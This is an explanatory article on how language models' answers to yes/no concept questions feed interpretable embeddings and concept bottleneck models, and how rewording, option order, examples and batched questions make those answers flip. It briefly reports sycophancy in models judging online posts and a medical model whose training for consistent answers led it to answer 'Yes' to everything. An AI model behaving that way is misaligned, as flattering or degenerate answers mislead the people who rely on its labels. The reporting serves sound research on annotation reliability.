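# Prompt sensitivity and self-inconsistency of language models answering concept questions

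## How a language model's answers become features

A question-answer embedding represents a text, a word or an image as a list of numbers, each recording the answer to one question about it. The answers come from a language model, a program that computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment in a text. Given a sentence and the question "Does the sentence mention time?", the model usually continues with "yes" or "no", which a researcher can store as 1 or 0.

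Search engines use other kinds of embeddings to compare texts, and scientists use them to predict things that go along with a text, such as a listener's brain activity. Most of these embeddings come from the inner layers of a neural network, and nobody can say in words what a given number in them means, whereas each number in a question-answer embedding has a label in plain English. These labels are most useful in fields where the goal is to explain something, such as neuroscience, medicine and the social sciences.

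A concept question asks whether, or how strongly, a named property applies to a given input, and the answering model is the model that answers it. A reader who sees a 1 under "mentions time" will assume that the sentence mentions time, but whether that assumption is safe depends on how the 1 was produced.

### From questions to a vector

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, introduced the method under the name QA-Emb. A researcher fixes a set $Q$ of $d$ yes/no questions, puts each one to a language model together with the input text $x$, reads off "yes" or "no", and stores 1 or 0. The embedding is the resulting vector

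$$v_Q(x) \in \{0,1\}^d .$$

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, give a toy case with three questions, which ask whether an article is about AI, about sports and about food. For the text "Apple is a technology company." the answers are yes, no and no, so the vector is [1, 0, 0]. (The first answer is debatable. The sentence does not mention AI, and many people would have entered 0.)

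A simple predictor then turns the vector into the quantity of interest. Benara and colleagues wanted to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and they used ridge regression, which gives each question one weight and penalises large weights. With $Y^{(i)}$ for the brain response to text $X^{(i)}$, $\theta$ for the weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to find

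$$\underset{Q}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\Big[\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i \big\lVert Y^{(i)}-\theta^{T}v_Q(X^{(i)})\big\rVert+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2\Big].$$

The inner minimum is routine to compute. The outer minimum is over all possible sets of questions, which no algorithm can search, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to write questions. It produced 674 in response to six different requests, and elastic net, a standard selection procedure, cut the list to 29 for the most compact version. Training therefore consists of choosing questions and fitting weights, without changing the language model.

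The set-up affects how much the answers can vary. Each input was ten consecutive words from a story, often cut off mid-sentence, although most of the questions ask about "the sentence". The researchers used two prompts (a prompt is the whole text that a model receives). One asked for yes or no followed by an explanation, and the other showed five worked examples and then asked for only yes or no. The main results come from an ensemble, which averages the answers over both prompts and two answering models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B. The formal definition above, which allows only zeros and ones, describes a single set of answers.

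Some of the requests to GPT-4 asked for questions that did not overlap and for diverse phrasing, but the final 29 questions include both "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?". These two phrasings of one concept are separate features in the published embedding, with almost equal weights. Elastic net tends to keep near-duplicates together, so this does not show that the model answered them differently.

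### Classifiers in place of model calls

QA-Emb needs one model call per question per text. The training stories in the brain study yield about 154,000 ten-word fragments, so asking 674 questions about each requires about 104 million answers. Benara and colleagues therefore also trained a much smaller network to imitate the language model and give all 674 answers in one pass. On new stories, it matched the larger model's answers 88.5% of the time.

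Sun and colleagues use this substitution routinely in their system, CQG-MBQA, which also generates the questions differently. They found that questions written from a few example texts were often too generic, and that many got a "yes" for almost any text. Their system therefore sorts 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters by similarity. It shows a language model six texts from one cluster, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and asks for questions that get "yes" for the six and "no" for the rest. In their example, the cluster contains texts about whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" fails because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are mammals, but a question about hunting by echolocation separates the cluster from all the others. The system then collects more test answers and scores each question by the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster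 minus the share outside it. Removing near-duplicates leaves 9,614 questions.

To answer the questions, the system asks GPT-4o-mini about only 1,000 texts per question, with up to 20 questions in one prompt, and trains a small classifier for each question on the replies. The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, and the embedding records a 1 if that number exceeds a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.5. For 10,000 questions and about 8.8 million passages, Sun and colleagues estimate that this costs $41, compared with $244,551 for asking GPT-4o-mini every question about every passage.

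The classifiers are less accurate than their overall agreement with GPT-4o-mini suggests. They reproduce 96% of its answers on new texts, but a program that always answered "no" would score 88%, because the base rate, the share of items for which the answer is yes, is only about 12% in that test. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" in 74% of the cases that the classifiers mark "yes", so roughly one in four of the 1s in such an embedding should be a 0 according to GPT-4o-mini.

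*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design. The method divides the texts into clusters, divides each cluster again, and generates questions by contrast at every level. The questions range from general at the top to specific at the bottom, with 861 at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. To give each specific question a parent one level up, the system rewrites the questions as statements and picks the general statement most likely to follow from the specific one. A person who wants to know why two texts count as similar can then read a few parent questions instead of a long list of detailed ones.

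Oda and colleagues also varied the threshold. Performance in comparing, clustering and retrieving texts peaked at a $\tau$ of around 0.3. At that setting, a text can receive a 1 even when the classifier assigns "no" more than twice the probability of "yes". They caution that a very low threshold may widen the gap between the model's standard for "yes" and a person's. The threshold that works best for these tasks may therefore not give the labels that best match a person's.

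*SCRIBE* (2026) uses a related method with graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Models rate how strongly a word is associated with a defined semantic property, which gives a graded number in each position.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a predictor that first assigns values to named concepts and then computes its output from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

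$$\hat{y}=f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ maps the input to $k$ concept values and $f$ maps those values to the prediction. In one of their applications $g$ takes a knee x-ray and estimates ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and $f$ computes the severity of arthritis from the ten estimates. Nothing else reaches $f$. A radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as a flaw in the image can overwrite that one value, and the prediction will change accordingly. As Koh and colleagues point out, such corrections make sense only to the extent that the values from $g$ line up with the true concepts, which they checked against labels from radiologists.

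Labels of that sort are expensive, and later versions let a language model supply them. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, define a concept by a question such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?", store the reply as $\phi_c(x)=1$ for yes and 0 for no, and pass the replies to logistic regression:

$$p(Y=1\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\phi_{c_k}(x)\Big),$$

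where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector of replies is the same object as $v_Q(x)$, and QA-Emb with its linear predictor has the form of a concept bottleneck model. The two differ in use. An embedding can serve for search or clustering without any outcome to predict, and it usually contains hundreds or thousands of questions. Feng and colleagues often use about five concepts, so each answer carries far more weight.

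They also warn against replacing the yes or no with a graded score. If the question is whether a bird has a grey breast, and the bird has a blue breast and a grey head, a person would enter 0. A graded score might be 0.2 because of the head, and the predictor can use that extra information although it has nothing to do with the concept on the label. A strict 0 or 1 avoids this leak, but an answer near the borderline can then switch all the way from one to the other.

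### What an answer depends on

The label on a feature suggests that its value depends on the input and the question. In practice an answer $a$ is a function of six things:

$$a=A(x,\,q,\,w,\,p,\,m,\,\varepsilon).$$

- $x$ is the input, for example ten words from a story.
- $q$ is the question in the sense of its meaning: does this text mention time?
- $w$ is the wording that expresses the question.
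- $p$ is the surrounding prompt: instructions, worked examples, the order of the answer options, a role such as "you are an expert", and any other questions in the same request.
- $m$ is the answering model, including its version and settings and, for a trained classifier, the threshold.
- $\varepsilon$ is the random draw, which covers whatever still varies between two identical requests.

Someone who interprets the feature assumes that $w$, $p$, $m$ and $\varepsilon$ make no difference. Nothing in the way a language model works guarantees this. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a study of text labelling for management research, spell out the mechanism. The instructions, context, question, item and answer options all join into a single string of text, $s$. The model computes a score $z_t$ for every possible next token $t$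 (a word or word fragment) and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t\mid s)=\frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(z_{t'}/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The probabilities depend on the question only through the scores $s$, which change with its phrasing and layout even when its meaning stays the same. A small shift in probability will not affect the stored value if "yes" has a probability of 0.97, but at 0.52 it can turn the value from 1 to 0.

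Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove the random draw, since the program then always takes the most probable token, but its output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering report from Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 that produced 80 different texts. The texts varied because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of addition, and that order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. However, all 1,000 texts agreed for their first 102 tokens, and a yes/no answer needs only one. At temperature 0, rounding should flip an answer only where "yes" and "no" are nearly tied.

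Sampling at a higher temperature can change the answer. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, asking which of two business plans was better, and the probability of the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The first plan was always the more probable choice, but a program that samples from these probabilities would pick the other plan between 8% and 32% of the time. Choosing between business plans is not a concept question, but the model produces a one-token answer in the same way.

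The line between $q$ and $w$ is partly a matter of judgement. "Mention a specific location" and "reference a specific location" are wording variants, rephrasings intended to keep the meaning. The QA-Emb list also contains "Is time mentioned in the input?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific time or date?", but a sentence such as "It took forever" could correctly get a yes to the first and a no to the second. Anyone measuring the effect of wording therefore has to decide first which pairs should agree.

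For others to reproduce a feature, a researcher must record the arguments of the function. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends logging the prompt texts, the model's name and version, settings such as temperature and random seed, and the time of each call. The time matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name, as Camuffo and colleagues note.

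### Self-inconsistency and human divergence

Two kinds of disagreement can make a feature misleading. Self-inconsistency is disagreement among one model's answers when the question and the input keep the same meaning, so $x$, $q$ and $m$ stay fixed while $w$, $p$ or $\varepsilon$ varies. Human divergence is disagreement between a model's answer and a human annotator's answer, or the average of several annotators' answers. The invented answers below show that either can occur without the other. Each model answers four wordings of "Does the sentence mention time?"

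| Sentence | People | Model A, four wordings | Model B, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| We left just after midnight. | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| She had been waiting for ages. | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| He put the keys on the table. | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| My grandfather's watch was gold. | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Model A's flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes between two conditions, is zero for every pair of wordings, but the model disagrees with people on half the sentences. It seems to respond to words connected with clocks, so "watch" counts and "ages" does not. Its answers have perfect reliability (repeated measurements agree) but poor validity (they do not measure the concept that the question names). A predictor built on this feature might work well, but the feature's label would be wrong. Only a comparison with human answers could reveal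 the error, because repeating the question gives the same answers.

Model B has a flip rate of 50% between any two wordings, and it gets one sentence in four wrong under each wording. A majority vote over the four wordings is right every time. A researcher who tried only one wording would report 25% human divergence, all of it caused by instability that the vote removes. The vote works in this example because the model gets a different sentence wrong under each wording. If it got the same sentence wrong under all four, the vote would get that sentence wrong too.

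*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared labels from prompts with equivalent meaning and found that agreement between prompts and accuracy against the reference labels capture distinct aspects of a model's behaviour, which supports treating the two separately. They are not independent, however. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 64 prompts per text and found that a model's answers generally varied more on texts that human annotators had disagreed on, though the strength and direction of the link differed between models.

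Human labels are also noisy. In their other application, Koh and colleagues found the labels for traits such as wing colour and beak shape in bird photographs so unreliable that they replaced them with the majority label for each species. When people split evenly over a sentence, a stored 1 and a stored 0 are equally far from the human average, and a model that switches between them may be reacting to real ambiguity in the text.

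## How rewording a question changes the answer

Almost any rewording slightly changes the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but the stored value changes only when the rewording changes which of the two is more probable.

### Why flips gather on borderline items

The margin between the two answers is the difference between their scores. At a temperature of 1, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

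$$m=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}=\ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}.$$

A program that records the more probable answer stores 1 when $m$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Rewording the question adds $\delta$ to $m$, so the answer flips only if $m$ and $m+\delta$ have opposite signs.

Suppose replacing "mention" with "reference" in "Does the sentence mention time?" lowers the margin by 0.5 for every sentence. The starting probabilities below are invented and cover only the replies "yes" and "no".

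| Sentence | p(yes) before | Margin before | Margin after | p(yes) after | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We left just after midnight. | 0.97 | 3.48 | 2.98 | 0.95 | 1, then 1 |
| She had been waiting for ages. | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.43 | 1, then 0 |
| My grandfather's watch was gold. | 0.20 | −1.39 | −1.89 | 0.13 | 0, then 0 |

All three margins fall by the same amount, but only the stored value for the sentence about waiting changes. A shift of −0.5 flips the answer only for sentences whose probability of "yes" started between 0.50 and 0.62. The flip rate is the share of sentences in that range, so it depends on the question and the texts as well as on the model. For example, far more texts are borderline on whether their tone is formal than on whether they contain a digit.

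In practice, rewording a question shifts the model's margin by an amount that varies from item to item. Part of the shift is common to all items, because the new wording sets a stricter or looser standard, and this part changes the base rate. The rest raises some margins and lowers others, so answers flip in both directions, and these flips largely cancel in an average.

Evidence for the mechanism comes from *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which varied only the spaces and capital letters in each prompt to make eight versions. The researchers checked whether a model gave the same answer to all eight and compared this with the probability it had assigned to its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the two correlated at between 0.30 and 0.67 in 13 of the settings tested. Confident answers were therefore more stable, but the correlation is only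 moderate, so researchers can't predict from confidence alone which answers will change. Three graduate students also answered true/false questions in the eight layouts. Two almost never changed an answer. The third did so 16% of the time, but even more often when the layout stayed the same, which suggests lapses of attention.

Some rewordings shift the margin so far that the mechanism no longer confines flips to close calls. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether a term covers a given item, a judgement that courts make when they interpret the ordinary meaning of a word and one that is very close to a concept question. Adding a negation to a prompt that asked for agreement moved the share of "covered" judgements by 44 percentage points in the base version of Llama-70B and by 46 in the version trained to follow instructions. Unless nearly half the items were close calls, a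 shift of that size also overturns answers that the model held with some confidence. (Asking for agreement also introduces a bias of its own.)

### How often a rewording flips a label

For milder rewordings, flip rates of around 5% to 15% are typical. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which labels work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, repeated its labelling of 1,000 tasks with three reworded versions of its instructions. The yes/no label changed for 11%, 13% and 16% of the tasks. The graded level of exposure, which the project also records, stayed within one step of the original for 96% to 98% of the tasks. Most changes were therefore small, as expected if flips happen near a boundary.

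The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each exposure level, so the flip rate among all tasks could be higher or lower. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, a 2024 study that sampled reasoning problems according to the model's confidence, addressed the same difficulty by reweighting its consistency figures to match the natural distribution of confidence.

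A flip rate also needs a comparison with plain repetition, since some answers change even when the wording does not. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four topics, using one base prompt and three rewordings, and ran each prompt three times at a low temperature. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same label in all three runs of the base prompt for 97.7% of the items. Under the rewordings, its label matched the base prompt's for 94% to 95%, so changing the words had an effect beyond chance. LLaMA-3-8B's three identical runs agreed on only 88% of the items, so the 6% and 8% of labels that changed under two of the rewordings are no more than repetition alone would produce. The third rewording changed 17%. Olmo-3-7B matched its own base labels in only 20% to 35% of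 cases, but its identical runs agreed only 34% of the time, so wording can hardly be the main cause of these mismatches.

Yes/no questions about opinions give similar figures. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had GPT-4o-mini write 200 questions on technology, public policy, work and education, with five rewordings of each. Five models answered them at temperature 0 and could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The measure was the share of answers to the rewordings that matched the majority answer for that question. This share was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly less for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B.

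These percentages make the models look more consistent than they are. If one of five wordings produces a different answer, the question still scores 80%, so the average would be 90% if half of all questions had one such wording and the rest had none. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged the behaviour of people in online posts under five wordings of the instruction, and four of the five wordings usually produced the same judgement.

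Agreement can also be high because a model gives the same answer to most questions. A model that answers "yes" to 90% of all questions will give the same answer to two wordings 82% of the time even if its two answers are statistically independent, since $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, and prompt stability scores apply a similar correction across many wordings. Alhetelah and Ahmad found a kappa between answers to the original and reworded questions of 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B. For the hypothetical model that answers "yes" 90% of the time, a kappa of 0.31 would correspond to a raw agreement of 88%.

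*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model that answers questions about medical images was rewarded only for giving the same answer to two wordings of a question. After one pass through the training data, this had accidentally produced a model that answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Rewording a question never changed its answer, so its flip rate was zero, but its answers were worthless. Adding a penalty for wrong answers restored a balance of 76 "Yes" and 82 "No", close to the true split of 79 each.

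The kind of rewording matters too. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds on yes/no questions: synonyms, antonyms, phrases that invite agreement (such as "right?") and stronger phrases of that sort. Antonyms were particularly disruptive, and many models answered "Yes" more often when a phrase invited agreement. Part of this tendency was present before the models were trained as assistants, and that training did not fully remove it. An earlier version of the work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after each change and found that worked examples in the prompt reduced the effect.

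None of these experiments used the question lists of a published embedding. The experiments on news topics and automation labels come closest, because the model reads a text and decides whether a category applies to it. Opinion questions give the model no text to check, which may make its answers less stable, so flip rates on opinion questions are only a rough guide to flip rates on concept questions.

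### Changed answers and changed replies

Researchers disagree about how much of this instability is real. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the replies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the results in two ways. The conventional way applies a fixed rule, such as comparing the probabilities of the listed options or searching the reply for an expected string. In the other, a second language model reads the reply and judges whether it matches the correct answer.

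The difference was sometimes very large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates under the fixed rule and 0.005 under the judge. This is plausibly because a model about to write "The correct answer is" gives every option letter a tiny probability at that position, and the most probable letter may not be the answer it would go on to give. Well-designed fixed rules, such as using software to recognise equivalent expressions on mathematics problems, produced results about as stable as the judge's.

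Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, rewrote 150 requests in five ways each and gave them to five compact models at temperature 0. When the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to the rewrites still contained the correct label. The other 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers, often because the model replied in conversational prose. In the news experiment, one rewording cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies containing valid JSON, the structured format the prompt required, from 99% to 31%, while 94% of its topic labels stayed the same.

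Better scoring does not remove the whole effect. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, enforced the output format, kept the answer options word for word and reworded only the questions, and the accuracy of two 7B models still dropped. One possible explanation, which the study was designed to test, is that the models had memorised the published wording of the test. Memorisation would not affect a newly written concept question. Hua and colleagues' templates, by contrast, changed the instructions and the layout of the options but not the questions, so their result concerns the surrounding prompt $p$ more than the wording $w$.

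The distinction between a changed answer and a misread reply matters less when building features than when ranking models. If a program looks for "yes" at the start of a reply and the model writes "The sentence does refer to time", the program may store a 0 that nobody later corrects. A benchmark would treat this as an artefact, but in an embedding it is an ordinary error. Rewording only the question and keeping the instruction to answer yes or no fixed should avoid much of this misreading, and counting the replies that contain neither word shows how much remains.

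### Stable averages, changing items

Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies, and their results show that an average can hide changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86% of the questions. Whether it answered the other seven correctly depended on the template, although its overall accuracy barely changed. The share of unaffected questions was 73% across all six benchmarks and 52% on the hardest, GPQA Diamond.

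The researchers take these numbers as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is a fair reading for accuracy, where gains and losses cancel. If 60 texts out of 1,000 go from 1 to 0 under a new wording and 60 others go from 0 to 1, the base rate stays exactly the same at a flip rate of 12%. Accuracy stays the same as well if half the changes are improvements. An embedding has no such protection, because each text keeps its own value. (Requiring agreement under all 12 templates is, however, a stricter test than comparing two wordings, so these shares overstate the flip rate between any given pair.)

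*SCRIBE* is the most direct test on concept questions. It averages four open models' ratings of words on 65 properties, each rated from 0 to 6. It changes one component of the prompt at a time and compares the results with human ratings of 535 words. The figures below are correlations with the human ratings, computed for each word across the 65 properties and then averaged over the words.

| Change to the prompt | Ensemble | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B |
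|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.767 | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.693 | 0.742 |
| "As" in place of "associated with" | 0.752 | 0.663 | 0.557 | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| "Characterized by" in its place | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.581 | 0.664 | 0.741 |
| Scale from 0 to 1 | 0.756 | 0.662 | 0.599 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| A description for every point on the scale | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.607 | 0.685 | 0.734 |
| Instruction to consider the word's meaning | 0.765 | 0.660 | 0.589 | 0.692 | 0.737 |
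| Property name added before the definition | 0.756 | 0.639 | 0.599 | 0.673 | 0.751 |
| No "You are an expert" | 0.698 | 0.580 | 0.576 | 0.615 | 0.656 |
| Property name without the definition | 0.599 | 0.498 | 0.445 | 0.507 | 0.587 |

Rewording the relation, changing the scale or adding the instruction about meaning changed the ensemble's result by at most 0.015. Single models changed more, by up to 0.059 for Mistral when "as" replaced "associated with". That is a rather harsh test because the new wording is barely grammatical ("To what degree is the word 'bus' as showing…"). The 70B model changed by no more than 0.009 under any rewording that kept both the definition and the expert role. Kang and colleagues also found the 70B version of Llama more consistent than the 8B version, but LLaMA 3 70B was among the least stable models on the opinion questions.

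The table measures how well each prompt's ratings match people's, which leaves open how well they match each other. If two sets of ratings, $A$ and $B$, correlate with the human ratings $H$ at $r_{AH}$ and $r_{BH}$, the correlation between them can be as low as

$$r_{AH}\,r_{BH}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AH}^2)(1-r_{BH}^2)}.$$

For a word with correlations of 0.767 and 0.752, the two sets of ratings could correlate with each other as weakly as 0.15. The true figure is surely much higher, since the same four models produced both sets, but it cannot be calculated from the published averages. Measuring the self-inconsistency would require comparing the ratings under the two prompts, word by word and property by property.

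Correlation is also unaffected by any change that shifts all ratings equally. When the prompt no longer called Qwen an expert, the correlation between its ratings and people's fell from 0.693 to 0.615, while its mean squared error nearly doubled, from 1.32 to 2.57. Much of that increase must come from a change in the level or spread of the ratings. A linear predictor can correct for a uniform shift if every text was rated with the same prompt. But a researcher who converts ratings to yes or no at a fixed cut-off, or who combines data from two prompts, would see many answers flip.

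### When a rewording changes the concept

Removing the definition lowered the ensemble's score by 0.168, about 11 times the 0.015 drop from the worst rewording. The full prompt is about how strongly a word is associated with "showing a lot of visually observable movement", while the shortened one has only "Motion". The single word leaves open whether a road or a strong feeling involves motion. The researchers point out that the people who supplied the human ratings also had the definitions. Deleting a definition changes the question $q$ as well as its wording $w$, and the drop is a reason to include definitions in concept questions even when the property's name seems clear.

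Opinion questions offer less obvious cases. One of Alhetelah and Ahmad's original questions asks whether higher education should be free for students, and a rewording asks whether it would be fair to make it accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours generous loans, or who worries about rent more than tuition, could answer the two differently without being inconsistent. One of the two researchers had checked all 1,000 rewordings by hand and adjusted about 7%, but this pair remained as the published example. Some of the instability they measured is therefore probably a correct response to a different question.

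Replacing a word with its antonym can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. If a text is of medium length, a model can correctly answer "no" to both "Is the text long?" and "Is the text short?" The swap tests consistency only when there is no middle ground between the two words, so a consistent model should reverse its answer.

Newer models do not write equivalent questions reliably either. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts once each, and 262 remained after two other models checked the results, a loss of 8%. In an example from the appendix of *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol received the beginning of a survey question without its answer options, misread it, and produced five rewrites that nobody could have answered with the original options. When the request included the options, all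 five rewrites kept the intended meaning. A researcher who wants variants of a concept question should likewise give the rewriting model the definition, the answer options and perhaps a sample text.

A simple way to check whether two wordings mean the same thing is to look for an input that would lead a careful person to answer them differently, such as "It took forever" for the two questions about time in the QA-Emb list. Wordings that agree on every clear case can still differ slightly on borderline ones, where answers flip most easily. Some of the flips in any experiment may therefore reflect a real difference in meaning. Researchers can estimate how many by also asking people both wordings, provided that the people answer one wording twice, so that lapses of attention are not counted as differences in meaning.

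## Effects of option order, examples and other material in the prompt

The material around a concept question can shift the margin between "yes" and "no", as rewording the question does. Besides the question and the text, the prompt may include the permitted answers, worked examples, other questions about the same text, or other texts for the same question.

### Context that should change an answer

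Some of these shifts are correct. For example, a model asked whether a passage about a knife describes a threat should answer differently for a kitchen scene than for an assault. As a simple test, the model's answer should change between two versions of a prompt if a careful person's would, and any other change is self-inconsistency.

An answer often should change when the passage gets longer. Suppose one of the ten-word inputs that Benara and colleagues took from stories was "She picked up the knife and turned towards her husband". Many people would say that this suggests danger, but would change their minds if the story continued "who was waiting for her to slice the bread". The longer passage is a different input $x$, so the two answers don't contradict each other. The choice of length still affects what the feature means. The people in the scanner had heard the story from the beginning,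 but each input to the model contains only ten words. A feature for mentions of time can therefore switch to 1 when "midnight" enters the window and back to 0 ten words later, although the scene is still set at midnight.

A long prompt can also cause errors that a careful reader would avoid. Camuffo and colleagues point to evidence that models give less weight to material far from the question. Extra length does not always do harm, though. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, padded the instructions for labelling tweets with background text until they were about two and a half times as long, and accuracy stayed the same in all eight models. (The tweets themselves stayed short, so this doesn't show what happens when the passage grows.)

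Other cases are harder to sort. In Camuffo and colleagues' comparison of two business plans, telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder moved its choices by 85 percentage points, but people in those roles might well disagree too. Naming Peter Thiel, a well-known investor, as a backer of one plan moved the choices by about 13 points compared with an unknown name. The researchers treat this as contamination, but the prompt asked which business was more likely to succeed, and a famous backer is some evidence of that. The name should make no difference to a question such as whether the plan mentions exports.

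### Option order and worked examples

Models sometimes favour an option because of its position, although changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" in the prompt should not change the answer. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve models compare pairs of responses and found a preference for whichever response came first. If every prompt in a project lists "yes" first, a preference of this kind pushes all the answers in the same direction and is indistinguishable from a preference for the word "yes" unless someone swaps the order.

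Worked examples can legitimately change a model's answers by clarifying the concept. An example that labels "She had been waiting for ages" as a mention of time shows that vague durations count, and a person would use that information too. The mix and order of the labels should not affect answers, but *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites earlier research in which examples shifted answers towards the most common and the most recent label.

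Examples in the prompt help more on some tasks than on others. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (September 2026), adding examples raised models' accuracy by an average of 23.9 percentage points on news topics but only 3.4 on legal text, and it made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate on both. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), adding one example to a legal annotation prompt lowered the accuracy of three of the five models, in one case from 67% to 57%. These results are a reason to test examples for a concept question on labelled texts before assuming that they help.

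De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested whether example images in the prompt help a model label other images. Their system uses GPT-4.1 to label images for a concept bottleneck model. Each prompt contains the name of a concept, a grid of 25 reference images that should show it, and a grid of 25 images to label. For the test, the model labelled 25 images for each of 293 attributes, 7,325 in all, from a set of bird photographs with human labels. One such attribute is the colour of a bird's crown. Accuracy was 69.5% with the reference images and 65.9% without them. The human labels are very noisy, so the difference is more informative than either figure.

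A second experiment tested whether errors in the reference images would cause errors in the labels. For each attribute A, the researchers picked another attribute B at random and replaced five of the 25 reference images with images that showed B but not A. They also added one such image to the grid to be labelled. If the model had learned from the references to associate B with A, it should have wrongly reported A in that image more often than in other images without A. It did so for 23.2% of the added images and 19.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.157$).

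De Santis and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the name of the concept. The result fits that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from 7,325 images, because each of the 293 requests contained only one seeded image. With so few seeded images, the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about eight percentage points. The researchers also never tested the same seeded images with clean references, so they cannot separate the effect of the faulty references from any effect of these images being harder to label.

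### Several questions in one prompt

Benara and colleagues ask one question per call, but Sun and colleagues put up to 20 in a prompt. The template that Oda and colleagues use contains one text and a set of numbered questions, and the model replies with a numbered list of yes/no answers. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so the probability of a list of answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ to questions $q_1,\dots,q_k$ is

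$$p(a_1,\dots,a_k\mid x,q_1,\dots,q_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p(a_t\mid x,q_1,\dots,q_k,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Each answer can therefore depend on all the questions in the list and on every answer before it. For example, answering "yes" to "Does the text discuss medicine?" may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to "Does the text discuss an illness?", whatever the text contains. The small classifiers trained on such replies answer each question separately, but they can still learn any distortion that the lists regularly produce.

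*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested prompts much like these. Models checked medical conversations against up to ten yes/no criteria, first one per call and then all in a single list.

| Model | Same verdict alone and in the list | Cohen's kappa | Conversations with no changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 0.47 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 0.63 | 22% |
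| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.75 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 0.78 | 36% |

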